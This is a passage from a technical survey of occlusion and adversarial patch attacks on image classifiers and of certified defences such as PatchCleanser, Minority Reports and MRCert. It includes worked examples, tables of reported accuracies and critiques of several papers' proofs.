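| What the adversary may do | Lowest total for class A | Accuracy (%) |
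|---|---|---|
| Put a flat 16×16 square anywhere | 15.4 | 100 |
| Write any pattern in a 5×8 rectangle | −0.3 | 0 |
| Change one quadrant by up to 8/255 per pixel | 12.4 | 100 |
| Change one half by up to 8/255 per pixel | 4.4 | 100 |
| Change every pixel by up to 8/255 | −11.6 | 0 |

The 5×8 rectangle covers 4% of the image. It makes the classifier fail because the adversary sets each of its 40 pixels to black or white, whichever is worse for the classifier, while a single-color square six times as large is harmless.

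A tester can compute the first three kinds of score exactly. Trying all 289 positions on 10,000 images takes 2.89 million predictions, which is feasible for a small network. For free contents and small changes, the tester has to rely on an attack, which gives only an upper bound on accuracy. If measured accuracy is higher against free contents than against a plain grey square, the attack was too weak, because the true scores cannot fall in that order. To prevent this, the tester can count an image as a failure if any of the more restricted tests has already fooled the classifier on it.

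### Searching for the most damaging mask

An adversary with a fixed fill can also choose the mask's shape. On MNIST there are only 225 positions for a 14×14 square but about 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 78 of the 784 pixels, a tenth of the image. The adversary can't try them all, so it has to search.

Lu, whose Master of Engineering thesis also compared coarse and fine masks, proposed two ways to do this. One uses differential evolution, an optimisation method that repeatedly updates a population of candidates. In each round, it makes new candidates by adding a multiple of the difference between two existing candidates to a third. Each new candidate replaces an existing one only if it does better. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, but running 400 candidates over 100 rounds would take about 40,000 predictions for a single image.

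The other method uses Grad-CAM, a gradient-based map of the regions that drive a prediction. It requires access to the network's internals but far less computation, because the map replaces trial and error in finding the pixels to hide. It is also less thorough, because hiding the regions that support the right answer doesn't always produce a wrong answer. The network may have enough evidence elsewhere in the image.

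Hiding fewer than 10% of the pixels was enough to fool the classifiers. Lu concludes that an attack can work by removing image content, without adding a perturbation. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the masks found by a search may cause errors through missingness bias as well as through the loss of evidence. Repeating the search with a second fill would help separate the two effects.

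The 10% is the size of the mask, so it can't be compared with a quadrant score, which is an accuracy. A mask that hides 10% of the pixels also can't be assumed to be an easier test than one that hides 25%, because the adversary can't choose a quadrant mask. An adversary who could hide any set of pixels up to a quarter of the image could use either kind of mask, so accuracy against that adversary could be no higher than in either test. The most informative comparison is with random masks that hide the same number of pixels with the same fill, because the difference in accuracy is then due to the adversary's search.

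### Rectangles with adversarial contents

Stickers and printed patterns let an adversary control what the mask contains. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) studied such attacks on faces and road signs. They used only digital images, so they didn't have to account for printing, lighting or camera angle, which make a real attack harder.

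They began by asking whether the usual defences work against such attacks. The face classifier distinguished ten people and was right on 98.94% of 470 clean test images. The adversary could draw any pattern inside a pair of glasses frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. Three kinds of hardened network faced this attack:

- networks trained with PGD on small changes to the whole image;
- networks trained in the same way but with a budget that grew in stages, up to 32/255;
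- networks with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

The best of them was an ordinary PGD-trained network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was less than 40% under a strong glasses attack, and its accuracy on clean images had fallen below 70%. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy under 20% against fairly weak attacks and often close to 0% against strong ones.

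These defences had trained properly. Against 20 steps of PGD over the whole image, at a budget of 8/255, the original network scored 0%, while a network trained in stages up to 16/255 scored 73.6%. Yet the networks trained in stages resisted the glasses far less well than the one that stayed below 40%.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks, and the distances support their explanation. On a 224×224 colour image, a budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of up to about 12. The glasses leave 93.5% of the pixels unchanged but can change the rest by any amount, which allows a distance of up to 99. As with quadrant masks on photographs, each attack allows some changes that the other doesn't.

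The results on road signs were similar but less extreme. The adversary put stickers on 40 stop signs, all of which the original network recognised when clean. The best PGD-trained network had under 50% accuracy against the stronger attacks, and the best version of smoothing had slightly over 60%.

To train a better defence, they replaced glasses and stickers with a more general attack, the rectangular occlusion attack, in which the adversary places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. A full search would run PGD inside the rectangle at every position, which takes a lot of computation. A 70×70 square fits into a 224×224 image in 24,025 places, so 30 steps at each would take about 720,000 gradient computations per image.

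Their attack separates the two choices:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and find the position where the classifier's loss is highest.
2. Fix the rectangle there and use PGD to find a damaging pattern for its contents.

The first stage can still take thousands of predictions. A faster version uses the gradient of the loss to pick promising positions, 30 for faces and 10 for road signs, and tries the grey rectangle only on those.

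The shortcut assumes that a place where a grey rectangle does harm is also a good place for a pattern. This is plausible when the grey hides important evidence, but a pattern can also add evidence for a wrong class, and it may do that best in an empty part of the background. The attack may therefore miss the worst rectangle. Running the second stage from several of the best grey positions would make this less likely.

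Training on these rectangles worked much better than the usual defences. On faces, the rectangles covered about 10% of the image. The networks trained on them were clearly more resistant to the glasses than any of the others, even though glasses frames aren't rectangular. A 100×50 rectangle and a 70×70 square gave nearly the same result. The networks also remained highly accurate when an adversarial patch covered 20% of the face, twice the area they had trained on.

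On the stop signs, the network trained with 7×7 squares scored over 90% against the stronger sticker attacks, or about 85% when training used the faster search. It still recognised every clean stop sign, but its accuracy on all kinds of sign fell from 98.7% to about 95%. The square worked significantly better here than a 10×5 rectangle of almost the same area, so the shape can matter. Each of the 40 signs is worth 2.5 points, so the difference between the two searches is about two signs. The gap between 90% and the other defences' 50–60% is too large to be explained by a few signs.

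Later researchers have reused the attack more than the defence. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022) included it among the tests of a network they designed to resist attacks and recognise when an image belongs to none of its classes. This shows that the rectangle attack has become a benchmark, but it doesn't add to the evidence for training on rectangles, which still comes mainly from the 2019 experiments with ten faces and 40 stop signs.

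The two-stage attack is a natural extension of an occlusion test for a tester with a CIFAR-10 network. Its first stage is a complete test that searches for the position of the hidden region and keeps the fill fixed, so one run can produce a score for that stage and another for the full attack.

### Attacks confined to half of the image

The word "occluded" sometimes describes a test in which the classifier still sees every pixel. In *Evaluation of adversarial attacks sensitivity of classifiers with occluded input data*, Sooksatra and Rivas (2022) use a mask to mark the half of an image, top or bottom, that an adversary can change. They were motivated by malware detection, where an attacker can alter only some parts of a program without breaking it, but they used images because the results are easier to see.

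Restricting an attack in this way takes one extra multiplication. For the fast gradient sign method, the step becomes

x* = clip(x + ε·sign(M·∇ₓL))

where M is 1 at the pixels the adversary may change and 0 elsewhere. The product is 0 outside the permitted half, and the sign of 0 is 0, so those pixels stay put. Clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1. The same mask works at each step of an iterated attack.

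Sooksatra and Rivas attacked convolutional networks whose clean accuracies were 99.39% on MNIST and 85.59% on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on images that the networks had classified correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, whole (%) | MNIST, top (%) | MNIST, bottom (%) | CIFAR-10, whole (%) | CIFAR-10, top (%) | CIFAR-10, bottom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 55.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 98.9 | 74.9 | 79.2 |
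| Iterated gradient sign | 88.0 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 100 | 99.9 | >99.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.1 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 100 | >99.9 | >99.9 |
| Saliency map (JSMA) | 92.9 | 79.2 | 74.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 99.2 |

The gradient sign attacks raised the maximum change per pixel value in steps of 0.02, up to 0.16. That is about half the usual limit on MNIST but five times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which explains why nearly every attack succeeded there. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the Euclidean size of the change and had no fixed limit. JSMA changes a few pixels by a lot and could alter at most 5% of the values.

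The rates appear to come from more images than the 200 per dataset that the paper mentions. One entry for the digit 1 is 99.91%, which requires at least about a thousand images of that digit and matches 1,134 of the 1,135 images of it in the MNIST test set.

On MNIST, the top and bottom halves look equally vulnerable on average, but the results vary by digit. The iterated attack fooled the network on 92% of sevens through the bottom half and 15% through the top, perhaps because a faint bar at the foot of a 7 makes it resemble a 2. For fours, the figures were 21% through the bottom and 62% through the top. In the paper's example, the attack joins the two upper ends of an open-topped 4, and the network reads it as a 9. An occlusion test on fours and nines depends on the same stroke, but the mask removes it from a 9 instead of adding it to a 4.

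Attacking a CIFAR-10 image was only a little harder when the changes were confined to half of it. The average length of a successful Carlini–Wagner change rose from 0.173 for the whole image to 0.270 for the top half and 0.256 for the bottom, factors of 1.56 and 1.48. The √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues gives a factor of √2, or 1.41, for a random half of the dimensions, which is close to both results even though the top and bottom halves aren't random.

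The same comparison is unreliable on MNIST. The paper describes its average budgets as covering successful attacks, but several are below 0.01, and the smallest budget tried was 0.02. The averages seem to include failed attacks as zeros.

In some of the JSMA results, an adversary limited to a smaller region succeeded more often than one with a larger region. On fours, the attack succeeded slightly more often in the top half (98.87%) than on the whole image (98.46%), although an adversary with access to the whole image could have made the same changes. Sooksatra and Rivas explain that JSMA ignores how much a pixel's value can still change. With more pixels to choose from, it can use up its allowance on ones that are already almost black or white.

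Another such failure occurred on a CIFAR-10 image of a car. The one-step attack on the top half of the car succeeded at a budget of 0.02, but at 0.14 the network again classified the image as "automobile". A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true worst case for the network can't improve as the budget grows. The attack failed at 0.14 because it moved too far in a direction that caused misclassification only close to the original image.

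The paper's main proposal is a way to predict which half is easier to attack without running any attack. Let Z be the network's class scores before it converts them to probabilities, and y the correct class. For each pixel i, the method multiplies three numbers: the slope of Z_y with respect to the pixel, the sum of the slopes of all the other class scores, and how far the pixel can move in the direction that lowers Z_y. The pixel's sensitivity is the absolute value of this product if the first two numbers have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

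Suppose that raising a pixel lowers the correct score at a rate of 2 and raises the others at a combined rate of 3. If the pixel's value is 0.2, it has room to rise by 0.8, and its sensitivity is 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. At a value of 0.9, it would be only 0.6. The sensitivity ratio for a region is then

ratio(M) = Σ(sᵢ·Mᵢ) / Σsᵢ

where sᵢ is the sensitivity of pixel i. The ratios for the top and bottom halves add up to 1, so the method predicts that the half with a ratio above 0.5 is easier to attack.

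On 200 random images from each dataset, the prediction agreed with the attacks 65.9% of the time on MNIST and 72.35% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four attacks. Random guessing would agree about half of the time, so the ratio is somewhat predictive. Averaging over each class before comparing the halves raised agreement to 67.5% on MNIST (27 of 40 predictions) and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 (35 of 40). The misses include the digit 4, whose average sensitivity was higher in the bottom half although the top half was much easier to attack.

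The ratio uses slopes measured at the original image, which describe the network well only for small changes to that image. This is consistent with the better agreement on CIFAR-10, where attacks needed much smaller changes. The ratio takes little compute and can help choose which region to attack first, but it can't replace the attack. It also can't predict accuracy with that half hidden, because that depends on how the network handles the remaining pixels.

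### Proving that no occlusion changes the answer

An attack that fails leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Formal verification tries to settle this for one image at a time. *OccRob* uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold together. The solver receives the network's weights, the image and the permitted occlusions, and has to find:

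- a position for the occluder and values for its pixels, within the stated limits;
- a wrong class whose score is at least as high as the correct one's on the resulting image.

Any solution the solver finds is an adversarial occlusion. If the solver proves that no solution exists, then no occlusion in the set, even one at a fractional position, can change the network's answer.

The difficulty comes from the network's activation function, usually ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Once the solver has fixed which of the two each ReLU does, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 600 ReLUs allow up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁸⁰. A good solver rules out most of them in large groups, though in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

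*OccRob* makes the problem smaller by expressing the occlusion as a few extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers take the occluder's position, size and colours as inputs and output the occluded image. In the paper's example, a 2×2 image has the pixels 0.4 and 0.6 in its top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in its bottom row. A one-pixel black occluder over the top-right pixel changes 0.6 to 0. Moving the occluder down by half a pixel makes it cover half of each pixel in the right-hand column, so their values become 0.3 and 0.36. The solver can then treat the position as an ordinary input and look for values that cause an error.

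The tool also saves time by dividing the possible positions into blocks, which it checks separately, and by trying the most likely wrong classes first, so that it can stop early if the network can be made to choose one of them. Dividing the positions made verification up to 8 times faster when the network was robust and 24 times when it wasn't.

The tests covered fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, trained on MNIST or on German road signs. The table gives results for an MNIST network with 600 ReLUs and the first 30 images of the dataset. The adversary could put a small window anywhere and change each pixel inside it by a limited amount.

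| Largest change per pixel | Images fooled, 2×2 window | Images fooled, 5×5 window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 22 |

*OccRob* calls these changes "multiform occlusion", but a change of 0.05 hides nothing. They are small changes within a region whose position the adversary chooses. The counts never fall as the budget or the window grows, which must also hold for the true worst case.

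In the hardest setting, the network is safe on only 8 of the 30 images, though the window covers just 3% of the picture. Proofs of safety took nearly six minutes on average on a 32-core computer, and about 7% of the solver's separate queries timed out.

With a single colour for the whole occluder, the tool handled squares from 1×1 to 10×10 pixels. It took three to five minutes per image on the largest MNIST network, where a more direct encoding of the same problem timed out. The largest square hides 12.8% of a digit image, about half as much as a quadrant. Modern convolutional networks apply their activation functions millions of times per image, which puts them far beyond the network sizes this tool handled. For such networks, proofs of resistance to patches rely instead on predictions on masked copies of the image.

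The paper also claims that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Here, checking a proposed harmful occlusion only requires applying it and running the network once. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in all cases.

The argument that the problem is also hard has a gap. *OccRob* shows that verifying an occlusion is a special case of a more general question about ReLU networks, which is known to be NP-complete, but special cases of hard problems can be easy. A proof of hardness would have to translate a known hard problem into a question about occlusion. The conclusion may still be right when the hidden region can sit at fractional pixel positions or its contents can be chosen freely, but it can't apply to whole-pixel positions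 and one fixed colour, where the tester only has to run the network on a few hundred masked images.

### One colour or a separate value for every pixel

*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) shows more clearly where the difficulty comes from. It studies binarised networks, in which every hidden neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

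For an occluder whose pixels can all differ, they translate a standard NP-complete problem into a question about occlusion. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Each pixel stands for one variable, light for true and dark for false. The network is built to change its answer exactly when the pixels make the formula true, so finding a harmful pattern is the same task as finding values that make the formula true.

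Their construction lets the occluder cover the whole image, which is hardly occlusion in the ordinary sense. The argument still holds for a smaller occluder if the image also contains pixels that the network ignores.

An occluder of a single colour is much easier to check. For a mask in a fixed position with colour c, the input to neuron k in the first hidden layer is

z_k = a_k·c + b_k

where a_k is the sum of the neuron's weights under the mask, and b_k collects everything that doesn't depend on the colour. As c increases, z_k can change sign only once, at c = −b_k/a_k. A first layer with 100 neurons therefore has at most 100 such breakpoints. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, no neuron in the first layer changes its output, so nothing later in the network can change either. One test colour settles the whole interval.

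In the paper's example, two neurons receive 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, which change sign at c = −1 and c = −1.5. Its method tests those two values and −1.6, which is just below the lower breakpoint, to cover all three intervals.

This recipe needs a correction when a_k is negative. For example, a neuron that receives 1 − c outputs +1 when c ≤ 1 and −1 when c > 1, so testing c = 1 and c = 0.9 gives +1 both times and misses every colour above 1. The correction is to test each breakpoint and one value inside every interval. With 100 neurons, that takes at most 201 colours per position. Checking a 14×14 square of any single colour at all 225 whole-pixel positions on an MNIST digit therefore takes at most about 45,000 predictions.

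The shortcut doesn't carry over to ReLU networks. A ReLU's output keeps changing with c between breakpoints, so neurons in later layers can add more breakpoints, and the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially with depth. A tester with an ordinary network can still check every flat fill by trying all 256 grey levels of an 8-bit image at each position, which takes 57,600 predictions per digit. Checking every fill isn't possible when each pixel can be chosen separately, since a 14×14 square can then be filled in 256¹⁹⁶ ways.

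## Using masked images to prove resistance to patch attacks

A proof based on predictions on masked images needs no solver or knowledge of the network's weights. It relies on the fact that a mask covering the whole patch removes everything the attacker changed.

Suppose an attacker pastes a patch onto image x, producing x′. The two images differ only under the patch, so if mask A covers the patch, applying A to either image gives the same masked image. The classifier must therefore give x and x′ the same label once they are masked. If it labels the masked clean image correctly, it also labels the masked attacked image correctly, whatever the patch contains.

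The fill can be any fixed value, such as black or the dataset mean. A blurred fill would invalidate the proof because it would still contain information from the patch.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they have to try many masks and decide which predictions to trust. Training against adversarial rectangles avoids this search but doesn't prove that the classifier resists patch attacks.

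### Sliding a grey square over the image

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, detect an attack by looking for disagreement among masked predictions. Against a 5×5 patch on MNIST, the simplest version of their defence works as follows:

1. Slide a 7×7 grey square over the digit one pixel at a time, which gives 22×22 = 484 masked images.
2. Classify each masked image and write the labels into a 22×22 grid.
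3. Examine every 3×3 block of the grid. If all nine labels agree, record a vote for that label. Otherwise, record an abstention.
4. If all the votes name one class, output it. If they name two or more, raise an alarm and give no label.

The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it can cover the patch completely at three horizontal and three vertical positions. The attacker cannot influence those nine predictions, which form a 3×3 block in the grid. If all nine are correct, the right class gets at least one vote. Any vote for another class then triggers the alarm.

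An image is certified if every block votes for the correct class on the clean version. The defence then either gives the right label or raises an alarm, wherever the attacker puts the patch.

The full defence replaces the unanimity requirement with a threshold on the block's average confidence, calculated after dropping the lowest of the nine values. A lower threshold certifies more images but causes more false alarms, which count as errors in clean accuracy.

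| Dataset | Low threshold: clean / certified (%) | Middle: clean / certified (%) | High: clean / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1 / 94.9 | 99.0 / 75.8 | 99.4 / 64.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.4 / 84.3 | 93.0 / 69.4 | 93.9 / 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8 / 77.6 | 90.6 / 62.1 | 92.4 / 43.8 |

An earlier method, which computes bounds on the values each neuron can take, certified 62.0% on MNIST and 30.3% on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 92.9% and 47.8%. Its task was harder because it had to give the right label and could not raise an alarm instead.

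McCoyd and colleagues trained their networks on images with a random square hidden, and also gave them the mask as an extra input. Without this training, the defence worked very poorly. The training hardly changed accuracy on unmasked images.

The defence as described has a gap at the image's edges. When a patch is in a corner, only one of the square's 484 positions covers it, because the square stays inside the image. Every 3×3 block of predictions then includes some that the attacker may influence. Nine positions of the square cover the patch only if the patch lies at least two pixels from every edge, as it does in 400 of its 576 possible positions on MNIST. Letting the square overhang the edge by two pixels, which gives 26×26 positions, would close the gap.

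A simpler rule raises an alarm whenever any two masked predictions disagree. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) calls the condition for passing this check "one-masking agreement". If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every mask, and each possible patch fits under at least one mask, an attack can't produce a wrong label without raising an alarm. The worst-of-set accuracy from an ordinary occlusion test is then a certified score for detection.

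Detection has an obvious weakness, since an attacker can trigger the alarm every time and leave the system without an answer.

### PatchCleanser's second round of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, add a second round of masking to recover the correct label:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different one, add every mask in the set as a second mask and classify the results. If they all match the first mask's label, output that label.
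3. If no mask passes this check, output the most common label from the first round.

The second round tests whether the first mask removed the patch. If it did, adding a second mask shouldn't change the label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label should change.

The guarantee holds if each permitted patch position is covered by at least one mask and the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A pair can be the same mask twice, so the label must also be correct under each mask on its own.

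To prove the guarantee, let y be the correct label, and let A be a mask that covers the patch in the attacked image. With A applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean one. The classifier therefore answers y under A alone and under A with any second mask. This rules out a wrong output at each step:

- **Step 1:** The labels can't all agree on a wrong class, because A gives y.
- **Step 2:** Suppose mask B gives a wrong label w. One of its second masks is A, and the classifier answers y under B and A together. The results don't all match w, so B fails the check.
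- **Step 3:** If the most common label is wrong, A is one of the masks that disagree with it. A passes the check in step 2, so the defence outputs y before it reaches step 3. If the most common label is y, step 3 outputs y.

The proof allows the attacker to know the network, the masks and the algorithm. It also holds for any classifier.

If the masks meet the first condition, certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the second. It equals the worst-of-set accuracy over all single masks and pairs of masks. With 136 masked versions of each image, a classifier could be right on 99% of all masked versions and still have a certified accuracy of 0%, because it would average 1.36 errors per image and a single error is enough for an image to fail.

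Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Xiang and colleagues' defended transformer had a certified accuracy of 90.2% and scored 93.7% against their stronger patch attack, so its worst-case accuracy on those images must lie between the two.

### How large the masks must be

Consider one axis of the image. A mask with side m covers pixels 0 to m − 1, and the next mask starts s pixels further along, where s is called the stride. A patch with side p fits under the first mask if it starts at pixel m − p or earlier. A patch that starts one pixel later must fit under the second mask, so that mask can start no later than pixel m − p + 1. This gives the coverage rule:

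m ≥ p + s − 1

If a mask m pixels wide moves s pixels at a time across an image n pixels wide, and the last mask sits flush with the image's edge, the number of positions per axis is ⌈(n − m)/s⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, a stride of 7 requires 11×11 masks. They start at pixels 0, 7, 14 and 21 along each axis, which makes 16 masks. The tester classifies each image under the 16 single masks and 120 pairs of masks, or 136 masked versions in all. Using fewer masks would save time, but each mask would have to be larger.

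| Positions per axis | Stride | Mask side | Masks | Masked versions per image | Hidden by one mask | Most hidden by a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 18 | 4 | 10 | 32% | 62% |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | 9 | 45 | 19% | 38% |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 136 | 12% | 24% |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 36 | 666 | 8% | 16% |
| 28 | 1 | 5 | 784 | 307,720 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The four plain quadrants fail the coverage rule, because a stride of 16 would require 20×20 masks for a 5×5 patch. No single quadrant completely hides a patch that straddles a border between quadrants, as patches do at 208 of the 784 possible positions (27%). The quadrants and their six pairs can therefore certify an image only against patches that lie entirely within one quadrant.

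Quadrant-size masks work if they overlap. Starting them at pixels 0, 8 and 16 along each axis gives nine masks, which together cover any patch up to 9×9 and produce 45 masked versions of the image. A quadrant test already supplies four of the nine single-mask results. If the patch is no larger than 5×5, the 14×14 masks in the table are better because they hide less and need the same number of predictions.

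### Certified accuracy and its cost

Using a vision transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, and 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2%. Its accuracy on images without a patch was within one percentage point of the undefended network's.

Using more masks increases PatchCleanser's certified accuracy but also its running time. On ImageNet, the undefended transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image. PatchCleanser took 78.8 milliseconds in its fastest setting, with 44.3% certified accuracy, and 672.4 milliseconds in its most accurate setting, with 62.2% certified accuracy.

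Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the image. A 112×112 patch is the size of a quadrant in a 224×224 image. To defend against it with 36 masks, each must be 130 pixels wide, and some pairs of masks together hide 65% of the image. PatchCleanser still certified 20.5% of ImageNet images against a patch of this size.

Training on masked images can matter more than the architecture. Xiang and colleagues trained with two random 128×128 squares hidden in each 224×224 image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8% for a ResNet and from 77.5% to 89.1% for a transformer. The transformer's higher accuracy is consistent with the evidence that transformers tolerate missing patches well.

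PatchCleanser certifies few images when a mask hides the only useful evidence, as can happen with traffic signs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested it on 2,000 images of German signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. Normally trained networks had 98–99% clean accuracy, but the defence certified only 1.7% of images with a small convolutional network and 4.8% with a ResNet-50.

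On the small network, single masks near the border caused error rates of about 3%, while the four central masks caused rates of 50–59%. The network couldn't distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign with the digits hidden, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on central ones. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. They trained each network only once per setting, but the gains are probably too large to come from ordinary variation between runs.

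Recent defences haven't clearly overtaken PatchCleanser on ordinary certified accuracy, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls it the state of the art for images with one label. In the table below, the patch covers 2.4% of the image in PatchCleanser's CIFAR-10 result and 2% in the others. The last three rows come from tests that Zhou, Wei and colleagues report in *MRCert* (2026).

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 certified (%) | ImageNet clean (%) | ImageNet certified (%) |
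|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 98.7 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE | 98.2 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| VOT-CrossCert | 89.3 | 68.6 | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| MRCert | 97.6 | 67.4 | 81.3 | 39.5 |

*PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the two rounds of masking to a network's intermediate features instead of the image. VOT-CrossCert uses smoothing, which runs a classifier on only part of the image at a time and combines its predictions by voting.

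MRCert has a lower certified accuracy than the other masking defences, but it provides a guarantee that they can't. PatchCleanser certifies clean test images with known labels, but a system in use may receive an image that already has a patch. The obvious adaptation is to certify an input if the classifier gives the same label with no mask and under every pair of masks. Zhou and colleagues prove that a patched version of a certified image can never pass this check if the patch fools the classifier, because one mask removes the patch and restores the original label, which differs from the label given with no mask.

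MRCert looks for a first mask under which the label stays the same when any three further masks are added. If it finds one and the input contains at most one patch of the stated size, MRCert is guaranteed to return the same label as it would for the clean image. That label can still be wrong if MRCert misclassifies the clean image. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images per dataset with 16×16 patches. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended network, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and 35.1% on ImageNet, while PatchCURE certified none.

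Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues report 38–40 hours for PatchCleanser.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim much higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser for the same patch sizes, using a single round of masking: 96.4% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on ImageNet. They arrange the masks so that k of them cover any given patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the predictions disagree, the defence outputs a class that appears exactly k times, or the most common class if there isn't one.

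The printed proofs show that the masks cover the patch, but they don't rule out an attacker manipulating the vote. Suppose there are 30 masks, six of which cover the patch, and the classifier labels the clean image correctly under all 30. If the patch makes 23 of the other 24 predictions "truck" and leaves one correct, the right class appears seven times instead of six, and the defence then outputs "truck". The reported figures therefore need a further proof before they count as certified accuracy in PatchCleanser's sense.

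Xiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a faster way to classify images. When two masks give different labels, their algorithm applies both masks together and discards at least one of them according to the result. If the classifier is right under every pair of masks, a mask that covers the patch is never discarded. With 36 masks, this method takes at most 71 predictions instead of up to 666, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower. Certifying a test image still requires checking every pair.

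### Several patches, other shapes and small changes

The defender must set a limit on the patch's size before choosing the masks. Certified accuracy falls if the limit is higher than necessary, and the guarantee fails if the patch exceeds it. The masks must also suit the patch's shape, because a long, thin patch can stick out from under a square mask of much larger area. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of a 224×224 image, Xiang and colleagues needed masks based on six shapes. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 82.6% against any such rectangle and 92.6% against a 1% square.

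Removing two patches takes two masks, so certifying an image requires checking every combination of up to four masks. With 16 masks, the number of masked versions per image rises from 136 to 2,516. On another sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 76.6% against two 1% patches and 91.2% against a single 2% patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or more.

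No set of masks protects against small changes spread over the whole image, because the changes remain in every pixel that the mask leaves visible. Without a defence, a 5×8 patch could always fool the linear classifier with the chessboard pattern of signs. PatchCleanser with sixteen 14×14 masks would certify all of this classifier's images against any patch up to 8×8, since the score for a class A image stays above 12 under every pair of masks. But if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction, the classifier gives the same wrong answer under all 16 single masks. PatchCleanser outputs that answer in its first round, so its accuracy is 0%, even though its certified accuracy against patches is 100%.
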